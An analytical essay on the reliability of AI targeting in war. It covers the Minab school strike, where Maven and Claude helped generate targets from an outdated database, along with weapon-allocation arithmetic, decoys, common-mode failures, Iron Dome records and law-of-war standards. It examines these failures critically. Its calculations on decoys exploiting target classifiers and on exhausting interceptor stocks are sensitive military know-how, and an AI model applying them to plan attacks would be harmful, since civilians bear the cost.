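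The building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to a *Washington Post* analysis of satellite images, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a wall had separated it from the compound since 2015, and it had its own entrances by early 2016. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* says the work was finished by 2017 at the latest, and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The main American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

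At least one American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the main database, and the note never reached the commanders. Staff also reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier investigation, explains that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and government auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

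*The New York Times* reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. That is a little puzzling, because images that old would date from about 2019, after the wall and the football pitch had appeared in commercial pictures. The military's image may have been less detailed, or the age may be approximate. If the date is right, a closer look at the old image would have been enough to catch the error.

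The schedule left little time for human review. Anonymous officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. According to The New Indian Express, diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before, so staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut hours of work on target lists to minutes.

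The fast pace continued for weeks. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the United States credited AI tools with producing about 1,000 targets a day and struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. They add that the first 100 hours brought more strikes than the first six months of the campaign against the Islamic State.

The school had stood in the same place for at least a decade, so Kuntz's argument that slow reviews let mobile launchers escape does not apply to it. Staff could have checked it in January, or in 2024. If rechecking each fixed target takes an analyst 30 minutes, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 42 analysts. Real checks may take much longer, but staff could have spread the work over months of peacetime.

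#### The checks that failed

The proposed target went through intelligence staff, image specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in its classification as military stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a false entry, together they would catch about 97 percent of false entries. If all five start from the same database record and check no other source, the reviews after the first add almost nothing. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones.

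Target vetting, a procedure in US doctrine for questioning the underlying intelligence, is optional. It is unclear whether Central Command, which ran the campaign, used it here. A former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people for the work.

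Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry. Similarly, people in the flight simulation assumed nothing was wrong when the computer gave no alert. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, said it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault, according to Zee News. Both accounts could be true. If the software had not been set up to find outdated records, missing them was not a malfunction, but staff who believed it was checking would have checked less themselves.

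Three of CNN's sources gave a different account of the warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Perhaps the accounts differ because the alerts appeared in one system while other staff waited for them in another. If CNN's sources are right, better detection alone would not have saved the school, because people under pressure were already used to ignoring warnings.

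Most of the staff responsible for protecting civilians had gone. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports that a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm, formalised in 2022, once had 200 people. Central Command's team fell from ten to one, though the command restored a handful of posts during the war. A related research centre shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Shoker and Dorsey. Such teams map schools, hospitals and other civilian sites around possible targets, but no one from these teams reviewed Minab before the strike. Nobody can be sure a full team would have found the school, but finding it was the team's job, and the evidence was visible in public satellite images.

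The Pentagon says that the same centre developed a map layer of civilian sites for Maven, and that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified this, and that the figure measures time saved. It does not show how many schools the tool finds.

#### What part the software played

No published account shows that a model misclassified an image of the school as a military building. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human mistake in wartime. Later accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry list overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

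The software's role in choosing targets is also disputed. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped select weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *The New York Times* was told that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers find points of interest. Whichever account is most accurate, an algorithm that ranked the site as important would have correctly processed a false entry, and a better score on an image-recognition test would not have changed that entry.

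The school is therefore a case of drift in the reference data, the records against which people and software compare what they see. The site had changed by 2016, but its record had not been updated. Kuntz's example of companies that discard their oldest data suggests one remedy, which is to remove each site from the target list after a set time until someone checks it again. Some targeting experts would also have software compare the list with public maps, so that it could refer a suspected school or clinic to an analyst.

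After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that search the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many anomalies they missed. The functions could also give staff more reason to assume that the software has checked everything.

The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Iran school strike. Some of its personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times, and officials said the investigation had been all but complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran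 school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth wanted to wait until after the elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report in November. Draft bills in Congress would force it to hand the report over, and the House version would require this within 30 days of the report's completion.

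Staff could test their present checks without the report by secretly adding 50 sites with known outdated entries to a practice list of 1,000 targets and sending it through the normal process at wartime speed. If the software and the reviewers together caught 40 of the 50, the process would probably catch between 67 and 89 percent of similar errors, and commanders would know that before the next campaign.

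## What uncertain accuracy does to military effectiveness

An error that both software and reviewers miss may lead to an attack on the wrong object. Besides the harm it does, such an attack uses a weapon and time that the commander needed for the enemy. Anyone forecasting an operation's results therefore needs an estimate of the algorithm's accuracy.

Kuntz's sensor and firing network has three stages: identifying targets, assigning weapons and firing. She expects most accuracy problems in the first stage, but the other two depend on its results. To assign weapons well, the network needs data on, for example, whether a bunker is deeply buried or a store contains biological agents that an explosion could spread. Kuntz thinks computers are suited to matching weapons to targets if the data are good, which she calls a big assumption. Armed forces already struggle to track which of their own weapons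 are available in a theatre. Delay before firing can cause new errors, because civilians may have gathered around a target that stood alone when the network identified it.

A simple forecast of how many targets will be destroyed multiplies the success rates of detection, weapon assignment and attack. Suppose 1,000 tanks are invading. The network detects 90 percent of them and assigns a suitable weapon to 95 percent of those, and the weapons destroy 80 percent of the tanks they attack. The forecast is 684 destroyed tanks. If spring leaves reduce the detection rate to 60 percent, the forecast falls to 456, which is too few if the commander must destroy 600 to stop the invasion.

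### Weapons spent on each real target

False alarms affect the forecast through the supply of weapons. Assume that the network fires one weapon at every object it calls a target, and that each weapon destroys the object it attacks 80 percent of the time. Then:

weapons per real target destroyed = 1 ÷ (positive predictive value × 0.8)

At a positive predictive value of 95 percent, the network uses about 1.3 weapons per real target destroyed. At 27 percent, the value the same algorithm had earlier when targets became rare, it uses about 4.6. With 1,000 weapons, it would destroy 760 real targets in the first case and 216 in the second. A planner who bought weapons on the assumption of 95 percent would, at 27 percent, run out after destroying fewer than a third of the planned targets.

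The 80 percent figure is in line with engineers' hopes. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) reports that designers expected each interceptor to destroy its target 80 to 85 percent of the time. Wilkening thought countermeasures could make this hard to achieve, and put Patriot's success rate in 1991 at 9 to 25 percent or even lower.

Firing two weapons at each object raises the chance of destroying it to 96 percent, if the misses are independent. It also doubles the number of weapons wasted on each false alarm, so at a positive predictive value of 27 percent the network would use 7.7 weapons per real target destroyed. Firing once, checking the result and firing again only after a miss also reaches 96 percent, but still uses 4.6 weapons. Checking takes time and a clear view of the result, and a fast attack may not allow either.

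More weapons cannot help against a target that the network never recognised. Wilkening's formula makes this limit explicit:

chance of destroying a target = T × (1 − (1 − k)ⁿ)

A defence can destroy a target only if it detects, tracks and correctly classifies the target and its command system works. If the chance of all this is 90 percent, and each weapon fired then has an 80 percent chance of destroying the target, one weapon gives a 72 percent chance of success, two give 86 percent and three give 89 percent. Firing more weapons cannot raise the chance above 90 percent.

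Decoys let an enemy exploit both problems. Suppose the enemy places 200 inflatable tanks among 100 real ones. At a lax threshold, the network recognises 90 real tanks and mistakes 100 decoys for tanks. It fires 190 weapons and destroys 72 tanks. At a stricter threshold, it recognises 60 real tanks and mistakes 20 decoys for tanks, so it fires 80 weapons and destroys 48 tanks. The stricter setting saves 110 weapons but leaves 24 more tanks in the attack. Which setting is better depends on how many weapons remain and how many tanks the defenders can let through.

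Wilkening expects defenders who know little about the enemy's warheads and decoys to set a low threshold for treating an object as a warhead, because any warhead they mistake for a decoy will get through. Defenders usually know least at the start of a war, so that is when they are likely to waste the most weapons on decoys.

### Copies of one model fail together

The calculations so far use a single accuracy figure, but two systems with the same average accuracy can lead to very different outcomes in a war. In the table, each system carries out 1,000 attacks in a campaign, and each weapon again works 80 percent of the time.

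| | System A, every campaign | System B, nine campaigns in ten | System B, the tenth campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real targets | 900 | 967 | 300 |
| Wrong attacks | 100 | 33 | 700 |
| Real targets destroyed | 720 | 774 | 240 |

Both systems choose correctly in 90 percent of attacks on average. System A's errors are independent of one another, so a campaign has about 100 wrong attacks, give or take 10. System B's errors come mostly from conditions that affect every attack in a campaign, such as snow or a new type of camouflage.

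Real networks may resemble system B because armed forces install copies of one model, with the same internal parameters, in many weapons. If one drone takes a snow-covered bus for a military truck, the others will probably make the same mistake with similar buses.

Missile engineers call this common-mode failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 8* (2016) criticises the assumption that failures of US interceptors against long-range missiles are unrelated, because the same component might fail in every interceptor or the enemy's countermeasures might confuse the whole defence. The group's *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a battery problem that apparently affected all interceptors of two types. The problem caused a failure only when a test put more stress on the interceptor, so earlier tests did not reveal it.

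An army could easily mistake system B for a better system than it is. There is a 59 percent chance that its first five campaigns all go well, which would leave staff with a record of 5,000 attacks, about 96.7 percent of them correct. If they treated every attack as an independent trial, they would calculate a margin of error of half a percentage point, even though they would have only five trials of whether a whole campaign goes wrong.

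Whether system A or system B is better depends on how many targets a commander must destroy, so a commander who knows only the average can't choose between them. If stopping an invasion requires destroying 500 targets, system A will almost certainly succeed and system B will fail one time in ten. If it requires destroying 750, system A will nearly always fall short, while system B will succeed about 87 percent of the time.

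Using several models would reduce the risk of a shared failure if they relied on different cues, such as heat and radar echoes, and learned from different data. Kuntz expects the small errors of separate algorithms to usually cancel out, but warns that they may sometimes all be in the same direction.

#### Attacks on friendly forces

Shared errors are especially dangerous near friendly troops. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) measures the danger by how much damage a weapon could do before a person corrects it. If a person approves each attack, they may stop the weapon after its first mistake. An autonomous weapon might keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same flaw might do so at the same time. Scharre calls the result "mass fratricide". If 50 weapons each attack every two minutes and their operators take ten minutes to notice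 the fault, the weapons will have made 250 attacks by then.

Scharre accepts that people also attack their own side by mistake, and that autonomous systems may do better than people in normal conditions. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* goes further and judges the real risk of fratricide and civilian casualties from the commonly discussed dangers to be low, because armed forces use weapons within a larger process. Staff can, for instance, keep a network away from areas where friendly units operate. This argument is good when the process contains independent information, but weaker when every check relies on the same record, as happened with the school in Minab.

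### Iron Dome's record and the size of the attack

Iron Dome is Kuntz's example of a smaller sensor and firing network that works, and several campaigns have tested it. The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome tech failure let in Gaza rockets* puts its effectiveness at 85 percent in 2012, 90 percent in 2014, 85 percent in May 2019, 90 percent in 2021 and 96 percent in August 2022. These rates exclude the many rockets that Iron Dome does not fire at because they will land in open country. *Israel’s Iron Dome system overwhelmed on October 7, inquiry reveals* (Tollast, 2025) reports that militants in Gaza fired about 4,500 rockets in 2021, and that Iron Dome shot down 735 of the 800 it classed as threats to populated areas.

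A campaign average can also hide a brief drop in performance. In May 2023 the Israeli military reported 90.5 percent effectiveness against more than 100 rockets over two days. A technical defect reduced effectiveness to closer to 60 percent against one volley of about 26 rockets, and some of the worst hits of those two days occurred during that volley.

On October 7, 2023, Hamas fired about 3,700 rockets in four hours, 1,400 of them in the first 20 minutes. JNS's *IDF report highlights failure of air-defense system on Oct. 7* and Tollast both cite a Channel 12 report on a military inquiry that found about half the rockets got past the defences. Some batteries failed at the start for reasons the report did not specify, and others ran out of interceptors. Hamas fighters had cut supply routes and killed three soldiers who were trying to bring more interceptors.

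According to Israel National News, the air force's own investigation found that about 1,000 of the 3,700 rockets were aimed at the area around Gaza, and that the defences intercepted about 500. Both accounts give an interception rate of about half, but of different totals. Half of all rockets fired is not comparable with the earlier 90 percent, which covered only the dangerous ones. Iron Dome clearly did much worse that morning than in earlier campaigns, but these figures don't show exactly how much worse.

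Running out of interceptors can produce such a fall without any loss of accuracy. Tollast writes that a battery can fire about 20 interceptors before reloading, although other descriptions give that number for one launcher and say that a battery has three or four. Suppose a battery has 60 interceptors and each succeeds 90 percent of the time. Against 60 dangerous rockets it stops 54, or 90 percent. Against 240 it still stops 54, or about 23 percent. A forecast based on its success against small attacks would greatly overestimate the share of rockets it could stop in a large one, even though each interceptor was as accurate as before.

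#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The highest recent figure for Iron Dome's success rate comes from its manufacturer. *Iron Dome nearly 99% effective against incoming missiles, maker Rafael's chairman says* (Scheer, 2026) reports Yuval Steinitz's claim that the system had been 98 or even 99 percent successful since October 2023 against some 40,000 rockets from Hamas and Hezbollah. The military's own count of launches towards Israel is lower, at 31,000 in three years of war, according to *100 אלף מטרות הותקפו, 31,000 שיגורים לישראל* (הכהן, 2026).

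Even with 40,000 rockets, a success rate of 98 to 99 percent would mean only 400 to 800 misses. The air force's figures imply about 500 misses on the first morning alone. Steinitz's figure may leave out that morning, or it may be too high. Outsiders can't easily check it, because the military stopped publishing launch numbers and interception rates during the 2026 war with Iran. According to Ynet's *Interceptor production outpacing Iran’s missile output, expert says*, the military wanted to stop enemies from estimating how many interceptors remain.

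Results against drones improved considerably. Early in the war, Hezbollah drones hit a surveillance balloon and a training base, where they killed four soldiers. During the June 2025 war, Israel intercepted 99 percent of about 1,000 Iranian drones, according to Calcalist. Fighter jets, helicopters and electronic jamming contributed, so this is not the rate for Iron Dome alone. In The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles*, an analyst used military statements to derive a rate of about 92 percent for Iranian missiles up to March 27, 2026. That is not Iron Dome's rate either, because defense against ballistic missiles falls mainly to other systems, such as Arrow.

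Michigan Public (2024) reported that Iron Dome struggled with Hezbollah's anti-tank missiles, which fly close to the ground. In October 2026, Israel National News' *IDF fails to intercept Hezbollah drones over Lebanon* (2026) reported that Israel had failed to intercept two of three reconnaissance drones over southern Lebanon in the previous two weeks. Three drones are far too few to give a reliable interception rate, and the report doesn't establish which system was responsible. Still, a planner should not apply the 99 percent figure from the Iranian attack to every drone.

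### When the interceptors run low

A war can use up a whole country's stock of interceptors as well as a single battery's. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, puts US stocks at fewer than 1,000 interceptors for Patriot and about 250 for THAAD, which also defends against ballistic missiles. The defences had stopped most Iranian attacks, but Park expects the small stocks to force commanders to take more risks with interceptions. The shortage also leaves the United States less ready for a war with China.

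At that point the harm from a false alarm goes far beyond the price of one interceptor. If crews fire two interceptors at each apparent missile, 250 are enough for 125 objects. If 50 of those are decoys, crews can engage only 75 real missiles. They can save interceptors by firing one at each object or by letting some missiles land, but then more warheads get through.

This also makes past results harder to interpret. After Iran's attack in October 2024, *Iran's October Surprise*, from the Modern War Institute, examined video of several missiles that appeared to land unintercepted. It suggested that Israel may have been saving interceptors. If so, counting those missiles as technical failures would underestimate the system's accuracy, though the damage on the ground would be the same either way.

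Steinitz denied any shortage in Israel. According to Ynet, a former head of Rafael's air defence division told Calcalist that Israel and the United States together were producing interceptors faster than Iran was producing missiles. Both men have an interest in the industry's reputation. Annual production also does little for a battery that has already run out of interceptors. Kuntz's network would face the same problem when attacking, and she writes that the United States would need far larger stocks of precision weapons to use it.

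### Using an uncertain network or going without it

Kuntz's case for accepting some uncertainty is strongest when an attack is fast and large, as in her tank invasion scenario. In such an attack, a commander should compare what would happen with the network and without it, because no perfect network is available.

Suppose that without the network, staff could destroy 150 tanks before the border while making five wrong attacks. System B destroys 774 tanks in a good campaign. In a bad one it still destroys 240, more than the staff could, but it also makes 700 wrong attacks.

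The choice then depends on how much harm a wrong attack does. If system B has a one-in-ten chance of a bad campaign, it destroys on average 570 more tanks than the staff and makes 95 more wrong attacks. Using it is worthwhile only if the commander considers a wrong attack less bad than letting six tanks through. Destroying six more tanks may justify a wrong attack on an empty decoy, but probably not one on a friendly company or a full bus. The law of war also forbids some such exchanges, whatever the military gain.

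The one-in-ten chance of a bad campaign may also be too optimistic. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that current models are most fragile, and people least able to step in, under the same conditions that make autonomy necessary, such as great speed and lost communications. If a bad campaign is as likely as a good one under those conditions, the break-even point falls from six tanks to about one.

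Counting destroyed tanks is also too simple if the defenders must destroy a certain number to stop the attack. If they need to destroy 500, they lose whether they destroy 240 or 150, and the network's 700 wrong attacks have gained almost nothing. If destroying 200 would delay the enemy until reinforcements arrive, even the network's bad campaign may save the country, because it destroys 240.

Before deciding, the commander would need estimates of the network's accuracy in this campaign and of how its errors cluster. The commander would also benefit from knowing how many weapons are left, what is near the targets, and how well people could do the same work in the same time. The human comparison is easy to neglect, and soldiers' accuracy in an unhurried test is weak evidence of how they would do against 1,000 moving tanks.

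The commander could learn some of this by launching a few weapons first. On average, system B would make fewer than one wrong attack in its first 20 in a good campaign and about 14 in a bad one. If the force checked those 20 and stopped after finding five or more mistakes, it would almost never mistake one kind of campaign for the other. In a bad campaign, it would lose 20 weapons instead of 1,000. This works because shared errors show up quickly, but someone has to establish what the first weapons hit before the tanks reach the border. The method can't help a crew facing a single hypersonic missile, because there are no earlier attacks to check.

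## What the law of war requires of an accuracy estimate

A commander who fires 20 weapons to find out how well a network is working has already made 20 attacks, each of which must be lawful. Most of the written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 member states. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

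None of these rules sets a permitted error rate. They depend on words such as "feasible", "doubt" and "excessive", which different people have to apply at different times.

| Legal step | What someone must know about accuracy | When | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | Whether attackers can direct the system at military objectives in its expected use | Before adoption, and after significant changes | Lawyers and testers |
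| Proportionality | How much harm to civilians to expect in this place | Before the attack | Commander and staff |
| Verification and doubt | How likely it is that this particular object is military | Until the attack on that object | Those who plan or decide on the attack |
| Cancellation | Whether new information contradicts the earlier judgment | Until it is too late to stop | Anyone able to stop the attack |

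Reviewers have seen the test results but do not know where the next war will be. Someone therefore has to pass on the test conditions, along with the score, to the commander, who knows the town and the enemy but may never have seen the tests.

### Weapons review for an unspecified use

Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Because nobody could examine every circumstance, the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol interprets this duty as covering only the weapon's normal use, as expected at the time of the review. Reviewers need not foresee every possible misuse.

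A target recogniser's accuracy depends on the place, the season and the enemy, whereas a rifle's normal use is much the same everywhere. Reviewers have to write down the use they expect, and their wording determines whether the test evidence supports their approval. Approval for "attacking military vehicles" covers a city in January even if testers flew only over a desert in June. The wording "attacking military trucks in open desert, in daylight, with little civilian traffic" matches that evidence and lets a commander tell when to ask for another review.

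The legal standard at this stage is low. A weapon fails as inherently indiscriminate if, in its expected use, attackers could not direct it at a military objective or could not limit its effects. A recogniser whose alerts are right only 30 percent of the time might still pass if it is meant for a stretch of sea that all civilian and friendly ships have left. Passing the review is therefore weak evidence that a weapon would be accurate elsewhere.

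The US Department of Defense has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974, before the Protocol existed. Its lawyers ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether its intended use would cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review before development and another before fielding.

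States agree less about when a change calls for a new review. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva, says states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. Retraining a model can change a weapon that much overnight. Suppose the old version of a model raised five false alarms on 500 civilian vehicles and the new one raises 20. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, and a fourfold rise in false alarms is surely significant. If new versions arrive every month, lawyers cannot repeat the whole review each time, but they could agree beforehand which changes in the test results would require a new review.

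The draft's wording covers changes to the weapon but not to its surroundings. It would not cover moving an unmodified drone from a desert to a city, although that could reduce accuracy more than any update. Directive 3000.09 is stricter, because a substantial change in the intended environment, the targets or the expected countermeasures can also require a new senior review. Under Article 36, lawyers could argue that using an old weapon in a new setting is a new "method of warfare", but it is unclear how many states would accept that.

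Software that only proposes targets may escape legal review. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the rules on weapons cover autonomous weapons because they use force themselves, which decision-support systems do not do. A state could still review decision-support software as a means or method of warfare. If it does not, software used in thousands of strikes may get less legal scrutiny than a new drone.

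### Rockets on Zagreb and shells on Knin

Article 51 of the Protocol forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia twice had to decide what a weapon's inaccuracy proves.

In May 1995 Serb forces in Croatia fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb on the orders of their political leader, Milan Martić. The rockets killed seven people and injured more than 200. Each unguided rocket could carry 288 bomblets, which spread over about two hectares. At its maximum range of 50 kilometres, a rocket could miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction. If it was equally likely to arrive anywhere within that distance of its target, the chance that its bomblets would cover a given building there was less than 1 percent.

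The trial judges found in 2007 that the forces had fired the Orkan rocket from the extreme of its range. They concluded that the rocket's characteristics and the range made it incapable of hitting specific targets. Appeals judges upheld the conviction in 2008. The trial judges also called the Orkan an indiscriminate weapon, but their reasons concern firing at long range into a crowded city. They set no maximum miss distance, and a shorter shot at troops in open country might be lawful under the same reasoning.

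In the second case, trial judges did choose a number, 200 metres. In 2011 they convicted two Croatian generals, Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač, partly for the shelling of Knin and three other towns in August 1995. The judges accepted that a shell landing within that distance of a military target could have been aimed at it. They treated shells that landed further away as evidence of an attack on the town itself.

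The appeals judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard in 2012 because the trial judges had not tied it to any evidence. The trial judges had accepted that accuracy varied with the weapon, the range and the weather, yet they applied the same distance to every town. Without the standard, the appeals judges could not rule out that gunners had aimed the distant shells at moving military targets. They acquitted both men by three votes to two. The dissenting judges criticised the majority for not saying what margin would have been right.

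Both cases concern dispersion, in which a person picks an aim point and the weapon misses it. A classifier's error is in the choice of aim point, so it can occur with almost no dispersion, as when a drone misidentifies a delivery van as an army truck and hits the van within a metre of its centre.

The reasoning in Martić still partly applies, because the judges asked what the weapon could do in the conditions of its use. Using a recogniser far outside the conditions in which it was tested is like firing a rocket at the limit of its range. But gunners have tables showing how dispersion grows with distance, and nobody has such a table for moving an algorithm from one country to another. Shells also scatter around the aim point, whereas a classifier may make the same mistake about every white van.

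Gotovina is useful mainly as a warning against relying on a numerical threshold without evidence to support it. Neither a prosecutor nor a defence ministry could cite a 5 percent rate of wrong identifications as proof that an attack was unlawful or lawful without evidence about that system in those conditions. Both judgments also come from criminal trials, in which prosecutors had to prove individuals' guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A state can break its duty to take precautions even if no one commits a crime.

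### How certain an attacker must be

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that its objectives are military. Many states understand "feasible" to mean practically possible, given the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. A crew facing a hypersonic missile can do far less to verify its target than a staff that chose a building to attack six months ago.

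Sari divides the attacker's duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the facts make the object a lawful target, and establishing which particular object the attack will hit. An algorithm's accuracy matters mainly for assessing reliability. If a drone labels an object a "military truck", a planner who doesn't know how often such labels are right in this district has not properly assessed the reliability of that information.

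The timing of verification is hard to settle for a weapon that finds its own targets. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must complete verification before launch, which he argues is impossible. At launch the operator has chosen only a category, such as military trucks north of a river, but the duty is to verify the actual truck, which the weapon may find an hour later. If so, either the machine performs part of the verification or a person must complete it after launch. The first option conflicts with the ICRC's position that nobody may delegate legal assessments to a machine, while the second removes much of the speed that makes such weapons attractive.

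If verification leaves some doubt, the Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian and to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action. The Protocol does not define how much doubt triggers these rules. When Britain ratified it, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information. In its commentary, the ICRC tells attackers to seek more information even if their doubt is slight. Since 2023, the Pentagon has instructed commanders in its law of war manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

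For attacks on people, the ICRC's and Britain's positions are close when a further check is possible, since an attacker could follow the ICRC by checking and then rely on the British reading if a small doubt remains. They differ when no further check is possible. A commander who is 85 percent sure that a man on a rooftop is a fighter would probably have to hold back under the ICRC's approach, but could argue under Britain's that a 15 percent doubt is not substantial. The commander could not rely on Britain's declaration if the target were a house, because it concerns only the rule on persons.

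In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), the legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued that the certainty required should vary with what is at stake. An attacker might accept more doubt about a suspected missile launcher than about a suspected supply truck, and less doubt if an error would kill many civilians. This resembles how commanders think, and it would explain why no single threshold works for every attack. The danger is that attackers begin to treat a target's importance as evidence of its identity, when a launcher's military value is no reason to believe that a particular vehicle is a launcher.

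#### Relying on a past test score

Courts generally judge commanders by what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information available at the time. In its 2003 Galić judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether it was reasonable for the attacker to believe that the target was military. Under this standard, a commander who was mistaken about a target may still have acted lawfully.

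The best authority for relying on a good accuracy record comes from a committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. It wrote in 2000 that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. It examined one such failure, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US officials had mistaken for a Yugoslav military agency. The bombs hit the building the planners had chosen and killed three people. The committee recommended against a criminal investigation, partly because other officials had given the senior leaders wrong information.

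A pilot also relies on the manufacturer's figures for a bomb without testing one over each new town, because the figures come with corrections for height and speed, and a bomb falls in much the same way over Belgrade as over Baghdad. The committee's high percentage came from one air campaign against one enemy. Neither comparison helps much with an algorithm tested on another continent.

A commander's reliance on a test score seems reasonable if staff have compared the test conditions with those of the operation and can explain why the differences should not matter much. If the score came without a description of the test conditions, asking for one may take five minutes, and the duty to do "everything feasible" surely includes that.

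An average score can also mislead a commander, who attacks one object at a time. Suppose nine in ten of an algorithm's alerts come from main roads, where 99 percent are right, and the rest come from near markets, where 60 percent are right. About 95 percent of all its alerts are then right, but an operator who can see that a truck the algorithm has flagged is beside a market cannot rely on that average. An operator who sees children climbing out of the truck cannot rely on any average, however high.

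### Proportionality and the duty to stop

The rule on proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, as Sari notes, so a planner first has to verify that the target is one. A planner who expects an algorithm to choose a civilian car in one attack out of five cannot count those deaths as incidental harm and weigh them against the tanks destroyed in the other four. Attacking the cars is a problem of distinction, which military advantage cannot resolve.

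Accuracy still affects the calculation in other ways. If software detects 80 percent of the people in a street and reports eight, the best estimate is ten, provided that it rarely mistakes other objects for people. If it cannot detect people indoors, there might be 40 people present when it reports eight. Staff who knew only how well the algorithm recognised trucks would miss these undercounts, because its accuracy with people is a separate figure.

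The forecast also depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander launches a group of autonomous drones that will strike 30 vehicles over three hours. If the launch is one attack, the commander has to estimate the total harm in advance, including harm on streets nobody has seen yet. If each strike is a separate attack, somebody has to make 30 judgments after launch. Armed forces may be tempted to choose whichever interpretation suits the system they have bought.

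Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This assumes that someone is watching and can intervene. A drone without a radio link may record a school playground clearly, but nobody will see the footage in time to stop the attack.

The law is less clear about what attackers must do when they learn that the algorithm itself is performing badly. If five of the first 20 strikes hit civilian vehicles, that does not make it apparent that the 21st target is civilian. But the commander can no longer reasonably rely on the old accuracy score to verify that target. In practice, the safest course would be to suspend the remaining attacks until someone can check the targets another way.

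### A desert system in a city

Suppose lawyers have approved an autonomous drone that attacks military trucks in open desert. In tests, it detected 90 percent of the trucks and mistook 10 of 500 civilian vehicles for military trucks, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. About 60 percent of the vehicles in the desert were military, so more than 98 percent of its attacks there would be on real targets. A commander now proposes to use it in a city where 1 percent of the vehicles are military.

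Even if the drone recognises vehicles as well in the city as it did in the test, it would attack 9 military trucks and 20 civilian vehicles for every 1,000 vehicles it examined. Only about 31 percent of its attacks would therefore be on real targets. Because the test included only 500 civilian vehicles, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 49 percent. City traffic and delivery vans could easily lower it.

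The review does not cover using the drone in towns, because the lawyers expected open desert. They would have to review it again for that use, with evidence from towns. They could reject the use or approve it only if a person confirms each target.

If the commander knew the 31 percent figure and launched the drone anyway, it would be very hard to argue that the attacks were directed at military objectives. The case would closely resemble Zagreb, because the commander would be using a weapon in a crowded city under conditions where it mostly hits the wrong things. A commander who had received only the 98 percent figure would have a better personal defence, but the state would still have to explain why nobody told the commander where that figure came from.

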